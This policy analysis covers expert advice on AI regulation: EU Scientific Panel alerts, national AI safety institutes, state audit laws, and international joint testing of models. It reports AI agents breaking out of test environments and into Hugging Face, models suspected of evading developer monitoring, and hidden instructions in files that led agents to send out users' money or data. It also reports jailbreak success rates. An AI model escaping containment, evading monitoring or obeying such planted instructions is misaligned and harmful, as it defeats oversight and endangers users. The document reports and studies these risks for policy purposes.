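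Regulators may also influence their advisers. Members of FDA advisory committees read a briefing from agency staff before they meet, and the staff often make their doubts about a drug plain in it. A committee that then votes against the drug may be following the agency's view.

The FDA also chooses most of the cases that committees see. It has little reason to call a meeting about a drug that plainly works, so committees get disproportionately many hard cases, which lowers agreement. But an agency that wanted to avoid embarrassment could skip cases in which it expected the committee to vote against it, which would raise agreement. Daval's team found that the number of meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021, so the choice of cases has become more important. A better test of influence would measure how often the agency changed its mind after a committee voted against a clear view that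 staff had published before the meeting.

An agency can sidestep its advisers' vote, as the FDA did with aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. In November 2020 the FDA asked a committee whether a single favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug works. Ten members voted no, none voted yes and one was uncertain. Seven months later the FDA approved the drug because it clears a protein called amyloid from the brain. The agency had a legal basis for this decision, but it had not asked the committee to judge that ground. Three members resigned, including Aaron Kesselheim, who later worked on Daval's study.

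### How a qualified alert works

Suppose some members of the EU Scientific Panel suspect that a model on sale in Europe can evade its developer's monitoring. The law, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*, allows an alert if there is reason to suspect either that the model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or that it meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk. Suspicion is a low standard of proof, but the risk has to be concrete, so a general worry about the direction of AI would not qualify.

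To issue an alert, the members must describe the facts, give their reasons and name a contact at the developer. Under the European Commission's regulation on the panel, a majority of all members, 31 of 60, must also support the alert, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. If 20 members don't reply, the alert needs the support of 31 of the other 40, or more than three-quarters.

The panel's rules of procedure must also cover voting by "silence procedure", in which a proposal normally passes unless somebody objects by a deadline. Counting silence as approval would make 31 much easier to reach. But a developer might well dispute an alert that depended on members who never replied, so the panel would be wise to count only explicit votes.

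The panel sends the alert through a secure online system and can later correct or withdraw it there. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide what to do. The Office can delay the start of that period by asking for more details, as it can with the panel's information requests.

If the AI Office decides to act, it must first inform the AI Board of member states. It can then demand documents, evaluate the model, or move towards ordering the developer to reduce the risk or withdraw the model. The secretariat appoints a rapporteur and two contributors from the panel to advise on these measures. An alert can also lead the Commission to classify a model as posing systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The developer must then assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack.

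The AI Office must examine an alert, but it can decide not to act and close it. Under Article 90, the Commission "may" use its powers but doesn't have to, although lawmakers wrote in the act's preamble that alerts "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations" (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 163*).

The AI Office doesn't have to tell the panel why it closed an alert. This is odd, because the same regulation requires it to give reasons even when it refuses a request for information. The public may never hear of a closed alert, because the regulation doesn't make clear whether alerts count among the opinions that the secretariat must publish. Requiring written reasons for every closure would add a few pages of work for the AI Office and would let the panel respond to those reasons.

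### What followed the October meeting

There is no public sign that the panel has sent an alert, though it could have sent one confidentially. The European Commission's page about the panel, updated on 5 November 2026, does not mention one, and neither does the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November.

The panel has had some influence without one. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner for technology, opened the special meeting on 9 October. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, she cited incidents in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluators had lost control of AI agents. The panel then contributed questions for OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office asked both companies about every case in which a model had broken out of its test environment, whether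 the EU was affected, and what they had changed since.

Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the AI Office had sent these further questions on 6 November, four weeks after the special meeting (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). An alert would have required a decision within two weeks, though gathering 31 votes might have used up the time saved.

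The special meeting can only have shaped what came after it. Mondaq dates the first requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring to 29 August, six weeks before the meeting, although Punto Informatico credited the panel's advice for requests on those subjects.

Virkkunen's account shows why the AI Office wanted help with its questions. She told the journalists that both companies had reported incidents, as the law requires, but that the Commission still had no overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and the companies were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing. Experts who have watched agents misbehave in tests are more likely to know which records would reveal an unnoticed case.

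It is less certain that the answers will lead to anything. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the Commission was already investigating both companies, after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. But in Lisbon, Virkkunen described opening investigations as a possible next step. The accounts may differ because one uses "investigation" for an informal inquiry and the other for a formal one.

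Lawyers also dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents, arguing that its research exemption puts testing outside the Commission's authority. Punto Informatico reports that a Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. If a court sided with the lawyers, the Commission might have no power to act on an alert from the panel about a model still in testing, however well argued.

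El Cronista reported that two panel members, Adam Gleave and vice-chair Nicolas Moës, argued at an event in New York in September that the world had so far escaped a major catastrophe either by chance or because the models had been pursuing very specific objectives. The panel may have seen little point in an alert, because the AI Office already knew about the breach and was using its powers. An alert is more useful when the AI Office has missed a danger or would prefer not to pursue it. In the second case, the freedom to close an alert without giving reasons would matter most.

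The panel met again on 23 November, in person for the first time. Members discussed their initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear risks. The AI Office invited them to suggest topics, so they can influence its agenda without the majority needed for an alert.

### Findings that nobody has to act on

Neither developers nor the British government has to respond publicly to the AI Security Institute's findings. A developer may fix a weakness because it wants a safe product or values the institute's help. If it refuses, no British law on frontier AI lets a minister hold back the model. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that the Trump administration lifted its block on early access on 11 October. The institute can therefore find problems before release again, but it can still only try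 to persuade developers to fix them.

CAISI's findings have no automatic legal effect either. In September 2025 it reported that AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were about 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted where the agents would encounter them. Lutnick, the commerce secretary, used the report to warn against relying on foreign AI, but it did not require companies that had already built products on DeepSeek to stop using it.

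In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, and CNA noted that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. A company could therefore release a model soon after a damning audit and face no penalty under the accord.

The audits might still have some effect through ordinary law. In a lawsuit after an accident, plaintiffs could cite a written warning against directors who ignored it. The Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers, might also pursue a firm that falsely advertised its compliance with the accord. Both routes depend on somebody choosing to sue, probably after the harm has occurred.

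On 13 October around 400 scientists from 34 countries argued that voluntary commitments were not enough, CNA reported. They called for an international body to set standards for containing models and keep a register of serious incidents. The AI researcher Yann LeCun did not sign, and has blamed the incidents mainly on engineering failures. He may be right about the cause, but inspectors in other industries find engineering failures, so binding rules on containment could still make sense. Virkkunen had told Reuters a few days earlier that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI. The act does at least let her office impose fines and issue corrective orders. Edwin Weijdema, an executive at the software company Veeam, expected the orders to outnumber large fines in the first year, and thought an order to stop using a system could hurt more than a fine (Help Net Security's *How to report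 an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026)).

### State laws on outside assessment

American states have tried to strengthen the legal basis for outside assessment. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, takes a small step by requiring large frontier developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks, though it does not require developers to hire any.

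Illinois's SB 315 goes further by providing for annual outside audits from 2028. Yearly audits are better suited to checking whether a company follows its own safety procedures than to assessing what its AI models can do. Models improve so quickly that an auditor's description of their abilities would soon be out of date, whereas a company's compliance changes more slowly and an auditor can check it from records.

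The choice of auditor matters as much as the timetable. Companies hire and pay the accountants who audit their books, and a firm that dislikes a strict accountant can look for a more lenient one. AI auditors paid in the same way would also be tempted to go easy on their clients. AB 1405, a bill that the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in 2025, would address part of this problem by creating a public register of AI auditors and setting standards for their conduct.

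Under California's SB 813, as state senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, the attorney general would approve private bodies to certify AI models, and a developer with a certified model would gain some protection in lawsuits over harm. The attraction is that developers would seek assessment without a regulator forcing them. The danger is that certifiers would compete for customers by being lenient, and a certificate that meant little would then make it harder for injured people to win compensation. El Cronista called SB 813 a law in September 2026, but a passing description in a news report is weak evidence that the bill took effect, or did so in its original form.

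McNerney and Moës argued at the New York event that strict rules in one jurisdiction spread to others, because training a frontier model costs too much for a company to make a separate version for each. Their argument is only partly convincing, because a company can add safeguards in one market without retraining the model, or release it there later, as several have done in Europe. An audit of how a company secures its models would spread more easily, since the company has the same laboratories whichever customers it serves.

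These laws also face federal opposition. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, so an audit requirement that starts in 2028 could be blocked before it takes effect.

### Whether a duty to respond makes advice stronger

The argument for a duty to respond is that it stops regulators from silently ignoring awkward advice, but the objection is that ministers who have to deal with the advice will take more interest in who is chosen to give it.

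The American vaccine committee is evidence for the objection. Federal law requires most private insurers to cover the vaccines that the committee recommends, and its votes also determine which vaccines a federal programme buys for children. A health secretary who wanted different coverage therefore had more to gain from replacing the members than from ignoring them. Similarly, the United States was unhappy with a series of WTO rulings and blocked the appointment of new appeal judges until too few remained to hear a case in December 2019.

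Advisers can be dismissed even when their advice has little legal force. Ministers had to consult David Nutt's council before changing the legal class of a drug, but they did not have to follow its advice, and he still lost his post. The conclusions of the vaccine committee and the WTO's judges, by contrast, took effect without a minister's agreement. A duty to explain leaves the decision with the minister, who therefore has less to gain from controlling the experts.

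Ministers in Britain have had such a duty to the Climate Change Committee since 2008. The committee recommends a limit on the country's emissions for each five-year period, and ministers who set a different limit must publish their reasons. They set the first six at the level the committee advised. Ministers must also respond to the committee's annual progress reports, which have been much more critical. In 2024 the committee found credible plans for only a third of the cuts needed to meet the country's 2030 target. It is easy to accept a limit that a later government will have to meet, and a regulator's formal agreement can hide how little it has done.

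The duty has not fully protected the committee from politics. In October 2025 Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, promised to repeal the act that created it. But repeal would need a vote in Parliament, which is much more public than leaving a report unanswered. On this evidence, a duty to explain is worth having as long as ministers cannot dismiss the experts at will. Giving advice automatic legal effect is riskier unless the experts' appointments are very well protected.

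Uptake has been high where a regulator had to make a decision anyway and received the advice in a usable form. EU medicines are the clearest case. The Commission must approve or refuse each application, the agency's opinion already contains the conditions and the label text, and the Commission has no separate team of scientists to draft an alternative. The ozone panels also did well, because governments had already promised to act and needed to know how.

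Regulators have also been more likely to follow advice when doing so served them better than departing from it. Countries that adopt Codex limits gain protection in trade disputes. The FDA's readiness to follow favourable votes fits the same pattern, since rejecting a drug that independent experts have endorsed would anger the company, patients and probably Congress.

A qualified alert would meet few of these conditions. It may arrive when the AI Office has no decision pending, and acting on it could mean a court case against one of the world's richest companies. The Office can also close an alert without explaining why. It is more likely to act if the panel names the document to demand or the test to run, as the panel in effect did when it supplied questions for OpenAI and Anthropic.

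## How institutes in different countries make their results comparable

A regulator is more likely to act on a finding if a second institute has reached it too. But if two institutes report different scores for the same model, the developer can quote the lower score while its critics quote the higher one, and nobody can tell whether one institute made a mistake or the two measured different things.

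Institutes sometimes run different tests instead of repeating each other's work. When the American and British institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in December 2024, they ran what NIST called "separate but complementary tests". This let them test more in the limited time they had access, but it couldn't show whether the two institutes would have got the same result on the same test.

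### Why one model can have two scores

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the ARC Prize Foundation on 3 September 2026, reports two scores for the model. The foundation is a non-profit that tests AI models on puzzles people find easy, and ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive games that come without instructions. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with a set-up that is the same for every company's models, and 99.9 per cent with one that used features OpenAI had designed for managing context, the material that a model keeps in view while it works.

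Both scores can be right. The lower one is better for comparing Astra with its rivals, and ARC Prize treats it as the like-for-like figure. The higher one is a better guide to what someone could do with OpenAI's own tools. If two officials quoted different scores, they would seem to disagree about the model, even though only the software around it differed.

Many other choices can make two institutes' results differ. Most of them appear in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a best-practice guide that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed in July 2026. A prompt that suits one model may work poorly with another. Testers can often set a model's "reasoning effort", which is how much working it does before it answers, and more effort generally brings better scores at a higher cost.

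Two institutes may be testing slightly different versions of a model, because the company hosting it may have compressed it to save money or limited how much text it can take in at once. The output can also vary when the temperature is set to zero, which should make a model choose the most likely word every time, because the way a provider groups requests together can change the output.

Scoring can make a larger difference than any of these. Suppose a model has a one-in-five chance of solving each task, and testers give it ten attempts at each. Its average score is 20 per cent. If one success in ten attempts is enough, it scores 89 per cent, since the chance of ten failures is 0.8^10, or 11 per cent. If it has to succeed in most of its attempts, it scores less than 1 per cent. The average describes ordinary use, but counting a single success as enough is closer to the situation of a criminal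 who can keep trying until an attack works.

### The three joint exercises

Members of the Network have published three joint testing exercises, which they ran more to learn how to test together than to score the models.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
| Members | United States, Britain, Singapore | All except the United States (language tests) | All except the United States |
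| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Two in each of two strands, unnamed |
| Subject | Maths, reading, general knowledge | Safeguards in ten languages | Agents: fraud, data leaks, cyberattacks |

#### A pilot on old benchmarks

For the first exercise, staff from three institutes tested a model that Meta lets anyone download. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, as the Network was then called, reported that its experts met weekly and recorded their choices. They used three public benchmarks, including one in 14 languages. According to NIST, the members knew that strong models already did too well on at least two of them for the scores to be very informative, but this did not matter for a rehearsal. One lesson was that small differences in method can affect results, as TechRepublic's *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* reported.

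#### Safeguards in ten languages

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts designed to draw harmful answers from two models. Singapore's institute ran the models in all ten languages. A third model marked the answers, and the institutes checked its marks by hand in the languages their staff knew.

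On average, 85 per cent of one model's answers and 74 per cent of the other's were acceptable. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round them. In the Japanese team's tests, jailbreaks succeeded against one model 64 per cent of the time in Japanese and 26 per cent in English. An institute that tested only in English would have seriously underestimated the danger to Japanese users.

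The exercise also showed how hard it is to ask the same question in different languages and countries. One prompt asked a model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a word that means "copy", which sounds innocent. Another concerned T.S. Eliot's poems. Canada's markers pointed out that the copyright had expired there in 2016, so a request that might break the law elsewhere was harmless in Canada.

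Human markers also judged similar answers differently. Two answers about disabling copyright protection had much the same content, but the French marker thought the details would help someone do it and the English marker did not. Vij and colleagues attributed more than 80 per cent of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the answers, which suggests that the human markers were not the main cause. The marking model was less reliable. It disagreed with the human markers on 19 per cent of the Japanese answers and 15 per cent of the Telugu ones, often because it accepted a harmful answer that began with a warning.

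#### Agents that fail for the wrong reasons

The third exercise moved from chatbots to agents. *International joint testing exercise*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the aim as making members' approaches to testing agents consistent. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Testers gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools such as a payment system. In some tasks the user asked for something criminal, while in others the request was innocent but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or data to somebody else. One model behaved safely in about 46 per cent of tasks on average and the other in about 23 per cent, far below the scores in the previous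 exercise.

These figures look alarming partly because they count incompetence as well as unsafe behaviour. On some harmless tasks, an agent that could not use its tools received the same fail as one that leaked a password. Agents failed to carry out roughly 30 per cent of the harmless tasks in English. Incompetence could also make a model look safe. Canada's team found that hidden instructions worked less well in Farsi than in English, probably because the models were worse at following instructions in Farsi. It expected the models to become less safe as their Farsi improved. A single pass rate therefore does not distinguish a cautious model from an incompetent one.

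The team drew the tasks from several public collections, and some of the simulated tools did not behave like the real ones. In a few cases the agent identified its environment as a simulation, and in one it created a false identity while advising the user to do so only for legitimate purposes. Canada's and France's contributors also reported different pass rates for the same model on the English baseline, 57 and 60 per cent, a gap of four or five tasks.

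#### Which settings matter

Britain led the cybersecurity strand. It ran the tests with Australia and the EU AI Office, as the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) announced. The testers used the benchmarks Cybench, which has 40 professional-level hacking tasks, and Intercode, which has 79 tasks. The United States took no part, but the testers used CAISI's version of Cybench.

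The three institutes first agreed on a common set-up of ten attempts per task, each limited to 2.5 million tokens (fragments of text). Each institute then changed a few settings and held the rest constant. Most of the changes made little difference, which the institutes had not expected. Rewording the instructions had no significant effect. Removing one of the agents' programming tools had no significant effect either, because the agents found other ways to run the same commands.

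The choice of benchmark mattered most. In the common set-up, one model solved about 68 per cent of Intercode tasks and 11 per cent of Cybench tasks. Both benchmarks are meant to test hacking, so two institutes using different ones could disagree about whether the model was good at it.

Seah and colleagues' detailed results show that raising the temperature reduced one model's success but hardly affected the other's. Their summary of findings swaps the two models. The error is small, but a government that read only the summary would choose the wrong temperature setting for both.

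The weaker model often stopped early on Intercode, while the stronger one hit the token limit on 81 per cent of its failed Cybench attempts. Doubling the limit to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes, because the model was repeating itself. This finding may already be out of date. Seah and colleagues warned that it might not hold for more capable models, and the Network's guide cites later British research in which larger token budgets raised success rates in cyber tasks.

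Some of the failures were the testers' fault. One Intercode task told the agent to open a file called "encrypt.txt" when the file was called "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another task needed a file from the internet, which the agent could not reach from its isolated computer. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 13 per cent of one model's failures and 40 per cent of the other's. A stronger model might have overcome these faults, but they probably made both models look weaker than they were.

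### Who actually repeated the measurements

The exercises compared how the institutes judged outputs more thoroughly than whether they could repeat a test. In both language exercises, Singapore ran the main tests and sent the outputs to the other members for marking, though Australia and Japan repeated part of the second exercise on their own systems, in Mandarin and Japanese. In the third exercise, France and South Korea ran variations with other models.

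*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined the role of each of the ten members in all three exercises. It distinguishes authority over the design of a test from control of the computers, funding and access needed to run it. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Kenya moved from marking answers in the second exercise to writing new fraud tasks and tools in the third, but no document records it running a model. By contrast, the paper found that the EU AI Office ran tests that others had designed.

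The evidence comes from published documents, so it does not rule out that Kenya's institute could have run the tests. But it suggests that ten members' support for a result may be much weaker evidence than ten separate checks. If Singapore's set-up contained an error, nine institutes could mark the outputs perfectly and still repeat the error.

The anonymity of the models is another obstacle. Seah and colleagues call them A to F and describe them only in terms such as "larger, closed-weights". Anonymity probably made it easier to publish unflattering scores, but it prevents outside laboratories from repeating the tests on the same models.

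### What members agreed in San Diego

Members met in San Diego in December 2025, with CAISI as host, to turn these lessons into common principles. The following February, the Network published eight areas of agreement, which NIST called a "preliminary consensus". They appear in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

Four of the eight concern how to run a test. Evaluators should:

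- decide what a test is for before running it;
- choose between measuring a model's best performance and its likely performance in ordinary use, and set it up accordingly;
- check the quality of their work even when money is short, for example by reading transcripts;
- consider different languages and cultures.

The other four are mostly about reporting. Evaluators should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, describe each test separately, state how uncertain the results are, and make the main findings clear to non-specialists.

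Few scientists would object to these principles, but they rule out some common practices. A developer that publishes one score without giving a margin of error or describing its prompts breaks at least two of the principles. In its own third exercise, the Network fell short on repeatability because it did not name the models it tested.

The members left five questions open. They had not decided whether every test needs a "risk model", a theory of how the ability it measures could lead to harm. They also disagreed about how flexible a standard report template should be. The other questions were what to test first when resources are limited, how much to disclose, and how to test a complete AI system instead of the model alone.

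Three members have since published answers to the last three questions, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). France's institute advised evaluators to first identify the decision their work will inform and the results that would change it, then run light tests before heavier ones. Canada's argued for openness about aims and methods, but for withholding dangerous test questions and details of jailbreaks. Singapore's described how to build realistic tests for whole systems. These papers are by individual institutes and do not bind the other members.

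### The July 2026 guide

The Network's guide is for outside evaluators who are running existing tests. It builds on a draft by NIST, which gave the United States a strong influence on the guide even though it had missed the latest joint exercise. The guide takes an evaluator through a test in roughly this order:

1. **Define the purpose.** Write down why the test is needed and exactly what ability it should measure.
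2. **Choose a benchmark.** Read some of the questions, and check that they are neither too easy nor too hard and that the model is unlikely to have seen them in training.
3. **Design the procedure.** Use the same scoring for every model. Prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to find each model's best performance.
4. **Draw out that performance.** Experiment with prompts on one part of the questions, and keep another part unseen for the final score.
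5. **Write the code and run the test.** Label every version, start with a small trial, and keep complete logs.
6. **Look for faults.** Read transcripts for signs that the model cheated, misunderstood the task or noticed that it was in a test.

The third step is a sensible answer to the ARC Prize puzzle. Two institutes that want to rank models should agree on the software around the models. If they want to find out the most a model can do, each should look for the best set-up, and they should expect to use different ones. In both cases, they have to mark the answers by the same rules.

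The fourth step matches the British institute's practice of tuning and scoring on separate tasks. The guide suggests using 70 to 80 per cent of the questions for tuning and the rest for the final score.

The guide covers only automated tests, in which software marks the answers, and mainly tests of what a model can do. It excludes tests of agents, safeguards and propensity, which is how a model tends to behave when nobody has told it to misbehave. It also excludes studies of how much a model helps people, assessments by specialists, and the interpretation of results.

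Automated tests are a sensible place to begin because they are cheap, new evaluators will probably run them first, and members were more likely to agree on them. Some of the guide's advice also applies to agents, which the Network has named as its next priority. The guide refers readers to more detailed work on agents and on studies of human users.

Even so, the exclusions cover most of what governments have worried about in 2026. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking actions, which an automated quiz would not have predicted. Governments need studies with human participants to find out whether a model would help a novice make a weapon, and they need to know whether safeguards work before deciding whether a firm may release a dangerous model. The Network's members had most recently worked together on safeguards, in their second exercise, and agents, in their third, and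 the guide leaves out both.

Because interpretation is left out, two institutes could follow every step and agree that a model scored 60 per cent on a test of laboratory knowledge, yet disagree about whether that is dangerous. Members may have been wise to leave the final decision to governments, since it is a matter of risk management. But experts could still agree on part of the answer, such as what score a trained biologist gets or whether earlier scores predicted success in a real laboratory.

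### When two results disagree

Measurement laboratories have long had to decide whether two different results conflict. In a typical comparison, one laboratory sends an object, such as a metal weight, to several others. Each measures it without seeing the others' results, then reports a value and an expanded uncertainty, which is a margin on either side of the reported value that should include the true value about 95 per cent of the time.

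The laboratories can then calculate the normalised error,

E = |x₁ − x₂| / √(U₁² + U₂²),

where x₁ and x₂ are the two results and U₁ and U₂ are their expanded uncertainties. A value of 1 or less means that the results agree within their stated margins. A value above 1 signals disagreement.

Suppose two institutes test the same model on 100 tasks each, and it solves 40 per cent of one set and 55 per cent of the other. The standard uncertainty of a success rate p on n tasks is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the expanded uncertainty is usually twice that. The first institute's is 2 × √(0.4 × 0.6/100), or 9.8 percentage points, and the second's is 9.9 points. The normalised error is therefore

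15 / √(9.8² + 9.9²) ≈ 1.07,

which is just over the line. The institutes should look for a cause, but they should not assume there is one. About one pair in 20 will exceed 1 by chance even if nothing is wrong. Ten institutes make 45 pairs, so about two of those pairs would probably raise a false alarm.

The calculation assumes that each institute drew its tasks at random from the same large pool, that the model tried each task once, and that success on one task did not affect the next. It includes only the uncertainty from sampling tasks, not from prompts, hosting or marking. Changing these assumptions can reverse the conclusion.

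| Situation, with scores of 40% and 55% | Normalised error |
|---|---|
| Different tasks, 100 each | 1.07 |
| The same 100 tasks, 35 of them solved in both tests | 1.57 |
| Different tasks, 25 each | 0.54 |
| Different tasks, 100 each, plus 5 points of standard uncertainty for the set-up | 0.75 |

When both institutes use the same tasks, neither can have had an easier set, so a 15-point gap is harder to explain by luck. To account for this, the formula must use the results on each task. In the table's second row, the model succeeded on five tasks only in the first institute's test and on 20 only in the second's. The gap depends only on those 25 tasks, and its expanded uncertainty is 9.5 points, compared with 14 for separate sets.

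The third row shows a drawback of the Network's advice on tuning. An institute that starts with 100 questions and keeps 25 for the final score avoids fitting its prompts to the test, but it doubles its uncertainty. Two institutes that did this would count as agreeing even if their scores were 15 points apart. The guide presents its percentages as a rule of thumb. Evaluators with few questions may need to find more before they can compare results.

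If each institute ran its 100 tasks ten times and wrongly counted them as 1,000 separate tasks, the normalised error would rise from 1.07 to 3.4. Repetition only reduces the randomness in the model's answers and cannot correct for an unusually hard set of tasks. If the model always solved the same tasks and always failed the rest, nine more runs would add no information and the normalised error would stay at 1.07. The correct figure normally lies between these two. In the third joint exercise, repetition helped because the two models succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on about half of the Intercode tasks, but the uncertainty fell only over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

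The last row shows the method's main weakness, which is that the wider an institute's margin of uncertainty, the more easily its result agrees with others. An institute that is honest about how much its set-up could have changed the score will have a wider margin, but one that exaggerates its uncertainty can match almost any result. The normalised error is therefore useful only if institutes calculate their uncertainties in the same way and have to justify them.

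### How countries accept one another's chemical tests

Governments face a similar problem with chemicals. Before a company may sell a new pesticide, it has to give each country's regulator safety evidence. If every regulator insisted on tests from its own laboratories, the company would have to repeat the same tests on many more rats without learning anything new.

In 1981 the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, agreed to accept one another's test data. The system, called Mutual Acceptance of Data, depends on common test guidelines, inspection of laboratories, and a duty to accept the results. Several other countries, including India, Brazil and Singapore, have since joined. The OECD estimated in 2019 that the system saves governments and companies about €309 million a year.

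The guidelines are very specific. The one for the Ames test, which uses bacteria to check whether a chemical damages DNA, calls for at least five strains and explains how to choose the doses and which comparisons to include. A regulator in Tokyo can therefore understand a study from Berlin without asking how the laboratory ran it.

The rules on laboratories followed a scandal at Industrial Bio-Test, a company that did a large share of toxicity testing in the United States. American inspectors discovered serious problems there in 1976, and investigators later found that the company had falsified data. Laboratories in the OECD system now have to keep records that let an inspector reconstruct a study, including its failures. National authorities inspect the laboratories, and experts from other countries check that the authorities do this properly.

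If a study meets both conditions, regulators in the other countries must accept the data and may not demand a repeat just because the work was done abroad. This duty is much easier to accept because regulators can still draw their own conclusions. One country may ban a chemical that another allows on the basis of the same study.

AI evaluation partly meets the first condition. The Network has agreed on general practices but not on particular tests with fixed tasks, settings and scoring. Its advice to keep logs, record versions and describe methods resembles the rules on laboratory records, but nobody checks whether evaluators follow it. No member has promised to accept another's results. Such a promise would also matter less than it does for chemicals, because most of the ten members have no law requiring developers to submit test data.

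AI models are also less stable than chemicals, which stay the same from country to country and year to year. A developer can change a model overnight without changing its name, so institutes would at least have to record exactly which version they tested.

The hardest problem is that AI tests can go out of date quickly. Laboratories have used the OECD's version of the Ames test, with revisions, since 1983, and a new chemical testing guideline can take many years to validate and approve. By contrast, models solved the British institute's Zero Energy test the first time it was used. If governments had given that test the legal standing of an OECD chemical guideline, they would now have to accept results that no longer distinguish between the strongest models.

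Chemical regulators have faced a milder version of this problem. Academic scientists complain that regulators give too much weight to studies that follow official guidelines and too little to newer methods that might detect other harms. Because AI tests become outdated much sooner than chemical tests, a duty to accept their results would need an expiry date.

The rules on records and inspection would last longer than particular tests because they don't depend on how difficult the tasks are. Whichever benchmark an institute used, an inspector could check whether it kept its final questions separate, saved the failed runs and reported its uncertainty honestly. The Network completed its guide about seven months after the San Diego meeting, which is faster than the OECD usually works. It could probably revise procedural rules every year, but it would struggle to approve new tests as quickly as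 models make the old ones useless.

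## Which designs suit the network of institutes

The Network has a coordinator but no body to decide who should act when two institutes disagree about a model that a firm is about to release, and common procedures do not settle the question. Since 2023, researchers have published several plans for international scientific advice on AI, and governments have adopted parts of them.

### What researchers proposed and what came of it

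In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) proposed a Commission on Frontier AI modelled on the scientific bodies that assess climate change (the IPCC), biodiversity and the ozone layer. Scientists would dominate its working groups, and its main decision-making bodies would ideally include people from every region. An agreed account of the evidence would help governments act together, because experts already disagreed about the dangers of advanced AI and governments might have to act before any of those dangers appeared.

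Ho and colleagues also had doubts about the commission because research on the risks of advanced AI was thin, whereas scientists on a recent IPCC assessment could draw on 14,000 papers. National interests could also politicise the commission's work. Ho and colleagues concluded that a commission with broad political membership might fail to reach consensus, and that rapid change might call for "more nimble" panels with less political authority. Two of the co-authors, Yoshua Bengio and Miles Brundage, now sit on such panels.

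Pouget and colleagues wanted a broad UN report and a separate annual one on advanced AI because they thought no single process could interest every government and also keep up with the technology. The UN could formally request the annual report as evidence, and the bodies writing the two reports could share advisers or observers. But neither body should have to wait for the other, since a dispute in one would then delay both.

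Both reports now exist, but contrary to the plan, governments do not approve the UN Panel's text. In that respect the Panel resembles the UN's committee on atomic radiation, whose scientists report directly to the General Assembly. Pouget and colleagues had considered that model but thought it better suited to a field as stable as radiation science.

They also rated possible hosts for the annual report, scoring the network of institutes "weak" on global inclusiveness but "strong" on withstanding political disputes. They thought its few, technically minded members were unlikely to have a serious dispute. The "strong" rating looks too generous after the American request to withhold models from Britain.

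The Oxford plan, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), would have had the General Assembly elect a council of 40 governments. Below it, a committee of 15 to 20 experts with no direct ties to governments or industry would write an annual UN report, drawing on four working groups of similar size. Governments could amend the report by a two-thirds vote, and any government on the council could add a dissenting footnote. Each working group could include up to three people with ties to industry. The British institute would help lead the group on AI capabilities and risks on behalf of the other institutes.

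The UN Panel's annual report and shorter briefs fit the Oxford plan. But the General Assembly left out the plan's council of governments, footnotes for dissent and fixed working groups, and it let employees of technology companies sit on the panel itself.

*Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) proposed three tiers of membership for the Network. Core members with established institutes would vote, associate members would join working groups, and observers, including companies, would take part in particular projects. A small secretariat would have permanent seats, probably for Britain and the United States, and one to three rotating seats. Joint funding would relieve the institutes that had been organising meetings informally and would help poorer members take part. Contributions could be voluntary at first and later depend on the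 size of each member's economy.

The members adopted a much lighter version. Britain acts as coordinator, and the joint testing exercises resembled the temporary, project-based working groups that Adan and colleagues recommended. There is no public sign of a joint fund or tiers of membership.

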